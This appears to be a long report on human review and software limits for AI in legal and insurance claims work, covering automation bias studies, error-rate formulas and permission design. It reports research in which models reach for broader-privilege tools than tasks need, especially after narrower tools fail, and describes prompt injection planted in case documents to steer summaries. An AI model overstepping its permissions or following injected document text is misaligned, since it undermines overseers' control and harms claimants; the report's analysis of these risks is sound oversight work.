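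The authorisation came with limits. Garfield takes a step only after the client has approved it, and it is not allowed to propose case law, which the SRA calls a high-risk area for language models. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also described supervision and monitoring, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that Garfield does not advise on the merits of a case, a limit the firm states on its own website.

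Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court. A freelance human resources consultant claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* says that Garfield's software did all the legal work before the trial, including the response to the counterclaim, the exchange of documents and the trial bundle. A barrister then presented the case. The consultant paid Garfield about £400, won the £7,000 and defeated the counterclaim.

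This is a very good result for someone who would otherwise have given up on the debt, but it is only one trial. According to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026), the firm says it has processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, or about £800 a claim. It does not say how many clients lost or how many claims the other side disputed, and drafting matters most in disputed claims.

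Garfield only partly fits the bounded design. Its software cannot start a claim or send a letter unless the client agrees, so the client keeps the decision and the system stays below level 6 on the ten-level scale. But after she agrees, the system takes the step itself and so acts outside the file. A mistake in what she approves can therefore reach her opponent or the court without anyone else handling the document.

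The choice of reviewer matters more. In Keller's firm, a lawyer checks the draft. At Garfield, the client checks it first. She is well placed to notice a wrong invoice number or a missing payment, but she is much less likely to notice that the reply to a counterclaim leaves out a good defence. The software does not advise on the merits, so she won't learn from it if the counterclaim is strong and she ought to settle. This limit prevents bad advice, but advice on the merits may be what a client facing a counterclaim needs most.

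The ban on case law is easier to defend. It removes the kind of error that fills Charlotin's database, and a claim for an unpaid invoice often depends on what the parties agreed and who paid. The ban does not prevent errors of fact, which can be serious in a witness statement. Garfield's software drafted four witness statements for the Wandsworth trial, according to Știrile ProTV's *O consultantă în HR a câștigat un proces*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's reporting.

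A court relies on a witness statement as the witness's own account, so fluent drafting can make it worse. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a police officer in a criminal case gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most tear-jerking statement possible, to get the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Nothing suggests that Garfield's software did anything similar, but any tool that drafts statements should keep the witness's original answers beside the text, so that the witness and a solicitor can see what the software added.

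The most important fact missing from the public accounts is how much of this checking Garfield's solicitors do. Because they are accountable, they have a strong reason to read the drafts. But if the number of claims grows faster than the number of solicitors, more documents will go out that only the client has read.

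## What human review catches and what it misses

Garfield's solicitors, Keller's lawyer and the insurer's handler will all miss some mistakes, even if they read every draft in full. How many they miss depends partly on the software, because people read the evidence differently if they see a machine's answer first.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can lead people to do the wrong thing or to do nothing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission errors and omission errors. A handler makes a commission error by accepting the software's date of loss when the police report in the file gives a different one, and an omission error by never asking about Keller's lost wages because the software didn't list them.

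Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even if the number is irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which experienced legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence, and the total affected their choice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists anchoring among the biases studied in jurors and judges. A suggested settlement range is probably a stronger anchor than a pair of dice, since the handler has good reason to think it relevant.

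Anchoring can also affect a handler who distrusts the software. Suppose it suggests $22,000 for Keller's injury, and the handler thinks this is low and offers $25,000. Without the suggestion, the handler would have valued the claim at $35,000. The suggestion cost Keller $10,000, even though the platform's log records that a person rejected it.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Experience helps people resist a wrong suggestion, but only to a limited extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

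| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial measuring automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against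 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Because the score covers all six cases, the loss on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Human review of AI-written text has had mixed results. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. But according to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, human review cut the share of computer-transcribed notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason for the difference is that someone checking a transcribed note can compare it with what was said, while a doctor has to open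 the patient's record to check a plausible reply. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. A handler reading a summary of Keller's medical records is in much the same position as the doctors checking draft replies.

These experiments use far more wrong suggestions than any office would tolerate, so the total harm they measure is larger than in ordinary work. But reviewers in ordinary work don't necessarily catch a larger share of mistakes. A handler who has seen 200 correct summaries in a row may check the next one less carefully than a doctor who has just noticed an error.

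Evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring, but it doesn't show what reviewers would do with a wrong suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. The paper takes this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. However, the result would have been the same if the doctors had barely looked at the chatbot's assessments.

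### A test with real court files

The experiment that most resembles work on a case platform comes from debt collection in Los Angeles. When a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so court staff are often the only people looking for mistakes in the company's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as the company suing too late, should have prevented the judgment. In another 10%, the court should have reduced the amount.

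The researchers then built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the passages it relied on, after the software has confirmed that they appear in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, and had up to 10 minutes per case. Their accuracy on four of the requirements was:

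| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised students' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent by about a quarter. The students caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without the assistant got right.

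This is good evidence that review can work when the software cites its sources and the reviewer can check each point in a minute. It is weaker evidence on serious defects because only 11 reviews in each group should have ended in rejection. Students working alone rejected the request in 8 of them, and students with the assistant in 9. The test also gave both groups a checklist and more time than court staff have. Most of the assistant's questions had answers in the file, unlike the question of how much compensation to award for neck pain.

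### How much error is left after review

A simple formula shows what review achieves. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils by changing them to something wrong. The share of results that are wrong after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the AI gets 5% of 1,000 dates of loss wrong, and a handler corrects 60% of the errors but changes 1% of the correct dates to wrong ones. Of the 50 wrong dates, the handler corrects 30 and misses 20. The handler also introduces about 10 errors among the 950 correct dates. After review, about 30 dates, or 3%, are wrong.

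Whether 3% is good depends on how often the handler gets dates wrong without AI. A handler who gets 8% wrong alone makes far fewer mistakes with AI, but one who gets 2% wrong would be more accurate without it, although perhaps slower.

| Situation | AI's error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 5% | 60% | 1% | 3.0% |
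| Review that catches a third of errors | 5% | 33% | 1% | 4.3% |
| Rushed review | 5% | 20% | 1% | 5.0% |
| Very rushed review | 5% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Better AI, careful review | 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.4% |

When time pressure reduces c to 20%, the office has almost the same error rate as with no reviewer. If c falls below about 19%, the handler introduces more wrong dates than they correct. The rushed handler still makes fewer errors than one who works alone and gets 8% of dates wrong, but people working alone also make more mistakes when rushed, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount of time.

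If the AI gets only 1% of its outputs wrong, even a careful reviewer makes the results slightly worse. As the software improves, an office therefore has to watch more closely for correct outputs that its staff change to wrong ones, which few offices count.

Reviewers can spoil many correct suggestions. In the Los Angeles test, the assistant was wrong 13% of the time on the date of last payment, and students using it were wrong 12% of the time. If they caught 60% of its mistakes on that point, they must also have spoiled about 8% of its correct recommendations. The radiologists spoiled even more. The inexperienced ones got about 20% wrong when the suggestion was right, and over the 40 mammograms with mixed suggestions they were wrong roughly 38% of the time. If they had copied every suggestion, they would have been wrong 30% of the time. The very experienced radiologists were wrong about 29%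 of the time, barely better than copying.

The formula counts all errors equally, so an office should apply it separately to each kind. For instance, c is probably much lower for omissions than for wrong dates.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

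| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| The pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| The pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The combination showed losses on decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and gains on creation tasks, such as writing text. The average gain on creation tasks came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. These results are more encouraging for using AI to help draft a letter to Keller than for using it to help decide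 whether to refuse her claim.

How well people and AI did together also depended on which was stronger alone. One research team used the same setup for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the handlers who most need the software's help are the least able to review its output.

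Newer AI hasn't removed the gap. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October with 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual figures may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier study, which drew on almost entirely different experiments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial that also fits the pattern, in which GPT-4 performed well alone but did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

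In these experiments, the researchers could tell whether the AI or the human was stronger because the tasks had measurable results. An insurer valuing injuries usually can't, so it would rarely know when the findings support removing the reviewer. The averages also don't show who bears the mistakes, and a system with fewer errors overall could still underpay more people like Keller.

Dividing the work may be a better response. In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the better results. For instance, the software could add up Keller's bills while the handler judges whether the accident caused her pain.

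### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Several laws now require a person to review what an algorithm recommends, and some insurers point to such reviews even when they last seconds. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such requirements can do harm. Governments allow an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, yet research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The condition therefore makes a flawed system look acceptable without preventing the harm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

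Some evidence suggests that a human reviewer makes a system look more acceptable. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People tend to see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges, but the experiments suggest that much of that gap can disappear when a human consults an algorithm and keeps the final say. People can't tell from such a description whether the human ever catches a mistake. A claimant who hears that "a person reviewed your claim" may therefore be less inclined to challenge a bad refusal.

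Green proposes moving responsibility to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review the plan. This would catch problems that no individual reviewer can fix, such as a tool that predicts something that shouldn't be used to decide benefits. European law reflects a similar concern in that adding a reviewer does not by itself move a system into a less regulated class.

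The best reply to Green is that an office can change what reviewers see, how long they have and what they check, and then measure how many errors they catch. The Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's mistakes because they could read the cited passages. A reviewer who is given only a prediction that someone will commit a crime has no source to check. Green's argument is therefore strongest against review of predictions, valuations and unexplained scores, and weaker against review of facts with source links.

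Anyone who makes this reply accepts much of Green's argument. If review works only when somebody has designed and tested it, a law or policy that merely requires a human reviewer protects nobody. An insurer that relies on human review should be able to say what share of errors its handlers catch, but present evidence suggests that few could.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Offices usually report the override rate, which is how often staff reject or change the AI's output. It equals ec + (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that staff catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they override. An office can't work out all three from the override rate alone. The imaginary offices in Leeds and York both had a rate of 1%, but in Leeds the AI was wrong 1% of the time and staff caught every error, while in York it was wrong about 10% of the time and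 staff caught about 10% of the errors.

A low rejection rate can be misleading, even when no AI is involved. The Los Angeles court rejected none of the 92 cases that Worledge and colleagues had sampled as requests for default judgment, although the companies' papers in six of them had major defects.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because reviewers could be correcting a poor AI's mistakes or making a good AI's output worse. They could also be making small changes while still anchored to the software's figure.

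Researchers separate these possibilities by recording what a person thinks before seeing the AI's answer. For cases where the two disagree, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance as the share of correct AI answers that they didn't switch to. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the person's first answer to calculate how well the person and the AI could have done together by making the best use of both answers. Most offices have no record of the handler's first answer, because the software shows its suggestion as soon as the handler opens the file.

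### Which remedies have evidence behind them

General warnings to be careful seem to do little. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer for filing briefs with invented citations. Scientific American reports that he had promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Warnings about a particular output may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may not account for the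 whole difference. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the result is weak evidence about an office where 1 in 50 is wrong. There, most red lights may be false alarms, and a green light on a bad summary could make the handler stop reading.

If the handler writes down a value for Keller's claim before the software shows its range, the software can't anchor that first figure. The written value also gives the office the record it needs to measure over-reliance. But the handler has to do the whole valuation, which removes most of the time saved. Judging first therefore makes sense for settlement amounts and refusals, but very little sense for labelling bills.

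Even people who have done the work themselves can defer to AI afterwards. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that in the last stage of the trial with about 100 law students, all of them used AI to revise a memo they had written. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. An office that asks for a first judgement should keep a record of it and require a reason for any large change towards the AI's figure.

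*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), as described by Worledge and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. This suggests that a platform should first show Keller's records with the important passages highlighted, and then offer the summary.

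Highlighting mainly makes checking easier, and may not make people more sceptical. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public used AI suggestions to assess tutoring. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on this over-reliance. It can also draw attention away from a passage the software has overlooked, like the January note on page 212.

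**Changing what the AI offers.** *Beyond Recommender* (2024) tested an AI in the role of devil's advocate. People followed wrong advice less often but rejected good advice more often, so both c and f in the formula rise. When the AI was weak, people made fewer mistakes of both kinds if it acted as an "analyzer" and did not directly present its prediction. For a doubtful injury claim, a list of evidence for and against may therefore be safer than a suggested amount.

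Managers can also direct staff towards tasks that are easier to check. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. Judges trained to use the assistant used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. Courts with more of these judges resolved 6.3% more cases at a typical level of exposure, and appeals fell slightly.

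This is the largest real-world test so far, and the result is impressive. But appeals are an incomplete measure of quality, because they leave out people who can't afford to appeal or don't know that a judgment contains a mistake. Summaries are also harder to check than they look, because omissions are easy to miss.

**Planting errors.** An office can estimate c directly by putting known mistakes into the AI's outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes this and outlines an experiment to test whether the drills, together with a simple warning system, reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't show that they do. The method is still a sound way to measure c if the planted mistakes resemble real ones. An office that plants only wrong dates won't learn how often its reviewers catch omissions.

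The exercise also needs enough planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A small office would have to combine results from several months and all its staff, which also makes the exercise feel less like a trap for one person. The platform must remove every planted error before anything leaves the office, including those the reviewer missed.

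A blind second check on a sample of finished files measures the errors that remain after review, including kinds nobody thought to plant as a test, but it is slow to detect rare ones. If the second reader finds 6 mistakes in 200 files, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The check also requires a full reading of each file, so the office should sample more of the files where a mistake would do the most harm and allow for that when it calculates the overall rate.

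The other remedies work only if reviewers have time to use them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check. Lawyers at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each file against more than a dozen legal requirements, and files average 55 pages. The law students, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected far more defective requests than the lawyers did, even without AI. That comparison can't separate the effect of time from that of the checklist, but a checklist is easy to introduce, so an office should try it first.

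Reviewing each file for ten minutes instead of four would take another 100 hours a month at 1,000 files a month. The assistant saved the students about 90 seconds a case, or 25 hours over 1,000 files, so the court would have to find the other 75 hours by hiring staff or reviewing fewer files.

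## Building the limits into the software

Rushed reviewers will let some mistakes through, so an insurer needs another way to stop a bad offer from reaching Keller's lawyers. It can instruct the AI never to send anything, or it can run the AI inside software that gives it no way to send. The two look the same in a sales demonstration, because the AI sends nothing in either case.

### Instructions and enforced limits

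A language model can't send an email by itself. It generates a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as "send email", and gives the details. The surrounding software then carries out the request. An instruction such as "never contact the claimant" makes that request less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the instruction is only more text for the model to process. If the software has no email tool, any such request fails.

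Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often models use more powerful tools than a task needs. They built 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the tools had broader powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip an approval step. They also made the narrower tools fail temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models used a broader tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

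Failures made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A buyer who tests a product while every connection works could miss most of this behaviour.

Adding written security rules to the instructions made models choose broader tools less often, but the rules helped less once tools began to fail. Training one small model to prefer narrower tools reduced how often it chose broader ones from 64.9% to 27.0%. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, was unreliable, and one model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after it. The main test did not forbid the broader tools, so these figures don't measure disobedience. A platform that never offers the broader tool brings the rate to zero without any training.

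*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which software can restrict an agent. In Keller's claim they might look like this:

| What the software restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Which tools the AI can see | It can search the file and save a draft, but has no tool for email or payment |
| Whether the current step needs the tool | It can save an offer letter only after the handler asks for one |
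| The details a tool accepts | The search works only with Keller's claim number |
| How much data comes back | The AI receives her medical bills but not her bank details |
| What one agent can pass to another | An agent that summarises records for the drafting agent can only read them |

Tighter limits can also keep the AI from seeing information it needs. If the search returns only records dated after the collision, the AI never receives the January note that recorded no neck pain. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging such controls by the legitimate requests they block and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

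### One offer, from draft to letter

Suppose the handler asks the AI to draft an offer to Keller. The AI has read-only access to her file, so it can't change the date of loss or delete a bill. It writes a letter offering $22,000, and the platform saves it with the status "draft". The AI can write new drafts, but it can't change that status.

A separate program with no AI in it holds the passwords and digital keys for email, payment and court filing, and sends only what a named person has approved. If the model generates a request to email the draft to Keller's lawyers without that approval, the platform records the attempt but doesn't send the email.

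The handler reads the file, raises the offer from $22,000 to $24,000 and approves the letter. The platform stores the handler's name, the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the letter's exact text, recipient and attachments. An hour later, a colleague asks the AI to shorten the letter, and the new version leaves out the date on which the offer expires. Before sending the letter, the platform recalculates the hash. It no longer matches, so the approval lapses and the letter goes back to the handler. The platform should highlight the changed words, because a handler who has to reread the whole letter after every small edit will soon stop reading it.

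The code detects changes to the letter but not to the reasons for it. If Keller's scan result arrives after the approval and shows a damaged disc, the letter still matches its code, though $24,000 may now be far too low. A careful insurer would also cancel the approval whenever a new medical report reaches the file.

Finally, the log keeps the AI's original version, the model that produced it, the handler's edit, the failed attempt to send and the approver's name. Neither the AI nor the handler can alter these entries. If Keller's lawyers complain, the insurer can show that a person raised the amount by $2,000, and when. The log can't show that $24,000 was fair, because that still depends on how well the handler reviewed the file.

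### Documents written to steer the model

Much of the text in a case file comes from the other side. A language model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text and can't reliably keep them apart. Someone could therefore put wording in a document to change how the model labels or summarises the file, which security researchers call prompt injection.

A steered model can use only the tools it already has, so withholding powers limits the harm it can do. In Keller's claim, it could produce a wrong label, a false value or a misleading draft, but it couldn't pay anyone. It also couldn't copy another claimant's medical records into a letter, because it can't open other claims.

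*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this kind of access control a necessary part of the defence, but adds that software must also separate instructions from data. This matters for case platforms because instructions in a document can steer the AI's summary and mislead a handler, even if the AI stays within its permissions. A platform can catch some attempts by comparing a document's stored text with the words visible on the page and warning the handler if they differ.

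### How the limits widen

Even with all these controls switched on, changes that seem too small to need approval can leave an insurer with software that decides claims.

Automatic acceptance often starts with harmless fields such as invoice numbers, which the platform accepts above a confidence threshold. Staff like it, and a year later the same rule may also cover injury severity, which the platform uses to calculate a suggested offer. The range the handler sees then depends on a judgement nobody checked, even though nobody gave the software authority to value injuries.

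Batch approval can satisfy every control without anyone reading the letters. If 60 draft letters were waiting at the end of the day and a manager added a button to approve them all, the log would show 60 approvals by a named person at 16:52, and every code would match. The platform could require the person to open each letter before approving it. People can open a letter without reading it, but the log would at least show how long each one was on the screen.

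Joining modules is harder to notice. Suppose one module labels claims, and another pays those labelled "simple". The labelling module has no access to payments, yet its labels determine who gets paid. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, provided that the link's score reaches a threshold the company has chosen. For links through shared data, the score is the highest value of this formula over everything the first agent can write and the second can read:

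F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both items, with 0 for the whole company and 1 for a department. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. If the payment module reads the finance department's bank details, the smallest unit that contains both those details and the claims department's label is the whole company, so D is 0 and the score is between 0.5 and 1. Two items inside the claims department score at most 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore flag every such link between departments and none within a department.

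Under this method, an agent's autonomy includes everything that the agents further along the arrows can do. That gives an insurer a useful map, although Parisel acknowledges that an arrow shows only that influence is possible. The same threshold would also miss a label that sends Keller's claim to a slow queue, because the label and the queue both belong to the claims department. (How the European Union's AI Act treats joined modules is a separate legal question.)

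The map also helps check approvals. Many offices don't let the person who prepares a payment approve it, a rule called separation of duties. An insurer might have one agent draft offers and another check them. If the checking agent reads a summary written by the drafting agent, it can miss anything the summary leaves out.

A new model version can change the results even though the enforced limits, such as permissions, stay the same. If the vendor's new model gives higher confidence scores, a threshold of 0.95 that used to accept 70% of outputs might accept 90%. The new model might also use broader tools more readily. Yang and colleagues found that models did so at rates from under 10% to about 65% on identical tasks. After an upgrade, an office should therefore send all outputs back to manual review until it has recalibrated the thresholds.

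### Two products with different limits

Litify, which sells a case platform to law firms, recommends choosing the limits task by task. Swartz (2026), in *AI-Powered Case Management*, suggests asking how badly an error would hurt the client, whether the firm could undo it, whether a deadline is involved and whether the task exposes confidential material. The answers place each task in one of four tiers:

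| Tier | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Acts | Checks some results later, if at all |
| Spot-check | Does routine tasks | Checks occasional samples |
| Mandatory review | Drafts | Approves before anything goes further |
| Human-only | May find information, but doesn't act | Decides |

Decisions about filing stay with a lawyer, and the AI never moves client money. The scheme is sensible, but some of the tasks that Swartz considers safe to automate now are riskier than they look, including detecting duplicate records. If the software merges Ruth Keller's record with her mother's because they share a telephone number, the mother's neck surgery appears in the daughter's file. The firm can undo the merger only after someone notices it. Swartz also considers internal summaries safe, but the handler who never saw the January note was relying on one.

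Swartz advises firms to choose a platform that lets them configure approvals for each tier. Firms will need that flexibility, but it also lets an administrator loosen the limits in a few seconds by moving a task from "mandatory review" to "spot-check". The platform should log that change as carefully as it logs an offer, and require a second person to approve it.

Davies' *Providing an Automated Solution for the Insurance Claims Industry* describes a British product called Lauri that goes much further. It handles low-value claims where the two sides dispute only the amount, including those that need a court to set it. According to Davies, the AI files the acknowledgment of service, the form a defendant uses to respond to a claim. It then books a barrister, sends the brief, manages payment if required and closes the case. An insurer's head of motor claims, quoted on the page, describes starting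 the process with one click and getting the outcome back "all without a human touch".

Lauri is therefore outside the bounded design, even though a person starts the process and a judge sets any disputed amount. A single click approves a court form, a brief and possibly a payment before any of them exists. If the file contains the wrong medical report, the barrister may be the first person with a chance to notice. Separate approvals for the form, the brief and the payment would take a few minutes and give the handler three chances to catch the mistake.

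Davies reports that more than 15,000 claims have been processed, saving over half an hour on each and cutting legal processing costs by more than 33%. If every claim saved half an hour, the total would be about 7,500 hours. Davies gives no error rate. Legora's *Better decisions across the lifecycle*, aimed at the same market, promises that all decisions remain "human-in-the-loop" while the product drafts decision memos and prepares files for litigation. It doesn't report how often people change those memos.

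### The case for more autonomy

A driver whose broken windscreen is plainly covered gains nothing by waiting a week for a handler to approve the claim. Each review also costs money, which policyholders eventually pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues for having a person review a decision only when the expected loss justifies the cost. If a review costs $15 and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a review is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $1,500, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. In a test on 1,000 records of AI agents doing programming work, adjusting the controls to what each agent had done cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, but programming mistakes are a poor guide to mistakes in injury claims.

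*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that models have improved substantially on legal reasoning and research tasks, but that their reliability is still limited on complex work with many steps. Most tests of legal AI consist of single questions and, according to *Legal Research Bench* (2026), generally don't measure whether an agent can produce a complete research answer. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark uses longer tasks from client matters, and in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of them.

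Strict scoring makes that result look worse than it is. According to *Parthenon Law* (2026), the Harvey test contains 1,251 matters with a median of 57 criteria each, and an agent that misses one criterion fails the whole matter. If mistakes were independent, an agent that met 97.6% of the criteria would miss between one and two per typical matter on average, and would pass only about 25% of such matters (0.976^57). A lawyer who reviews the draft may be able to fix those misses quickly, so the result is encouraging for drafting but much less so for an agent that files its own work.

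Low hallucination rates are a weak argument for autonomy. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 0.6% for the smaller of two models built by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They plan to move from consultation to "closed-loop business transactions". The test behind the 0.6% checks whether a summary contains anything that its source doesn't support. A summary that leaves out Keller's January note would still pass if the source supports everything in it. The same model scored at most 77.5% on questions that required reasoning about claims.

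There are few measured results for agents that handle claims, and those cited here don't show that an agent could safely settle Keller's claim. *Governing the Edge* (2026) cites a system of several agents that evaluated property claims with up to 92.9% accuracy, so at least seven in every 100 evaluations were wrong. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), agents improved accuracy on the cases where ordinary automation was most fragile. But that study used simulated data and concerned whether to insure a business, not whether to pay a claim. It also concludes that agents are most valuable when they work with people.

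### The case against

The strongest objection to me-first cost calculations is that the insurer and the claimant lose from different mistakes.

An insurer that counts only its own losses will review payments that might be too high and ignore offers that might be too low. If an AI error leads the insurer to pay Keller $15,000 for an injury worth $24,000, she loses $9,000 and the insurer saves it. If the insurer counts her loss too, a 1% chance of that error costs $90 on average, which justifies a $15 review.

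*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) shows how this bias can enter the design. It proposes a claims agent that manages the amount and timing of payments. The agent's stated purpose includes fair and timely payment, but its formula minimises expected payments plus the cost of delay, between the contractual minimum and the policy limit. That is reasonable when the contract fixes the amount. But if Keller's injury could plausibly be worth anything from $15,000 to $35,000, the formula favours treating the lowest defensible figure as the minimum. The cost of delay can include legal escalation, so the formula may also favour paying more to people who are likely to sue than to people who will give up.

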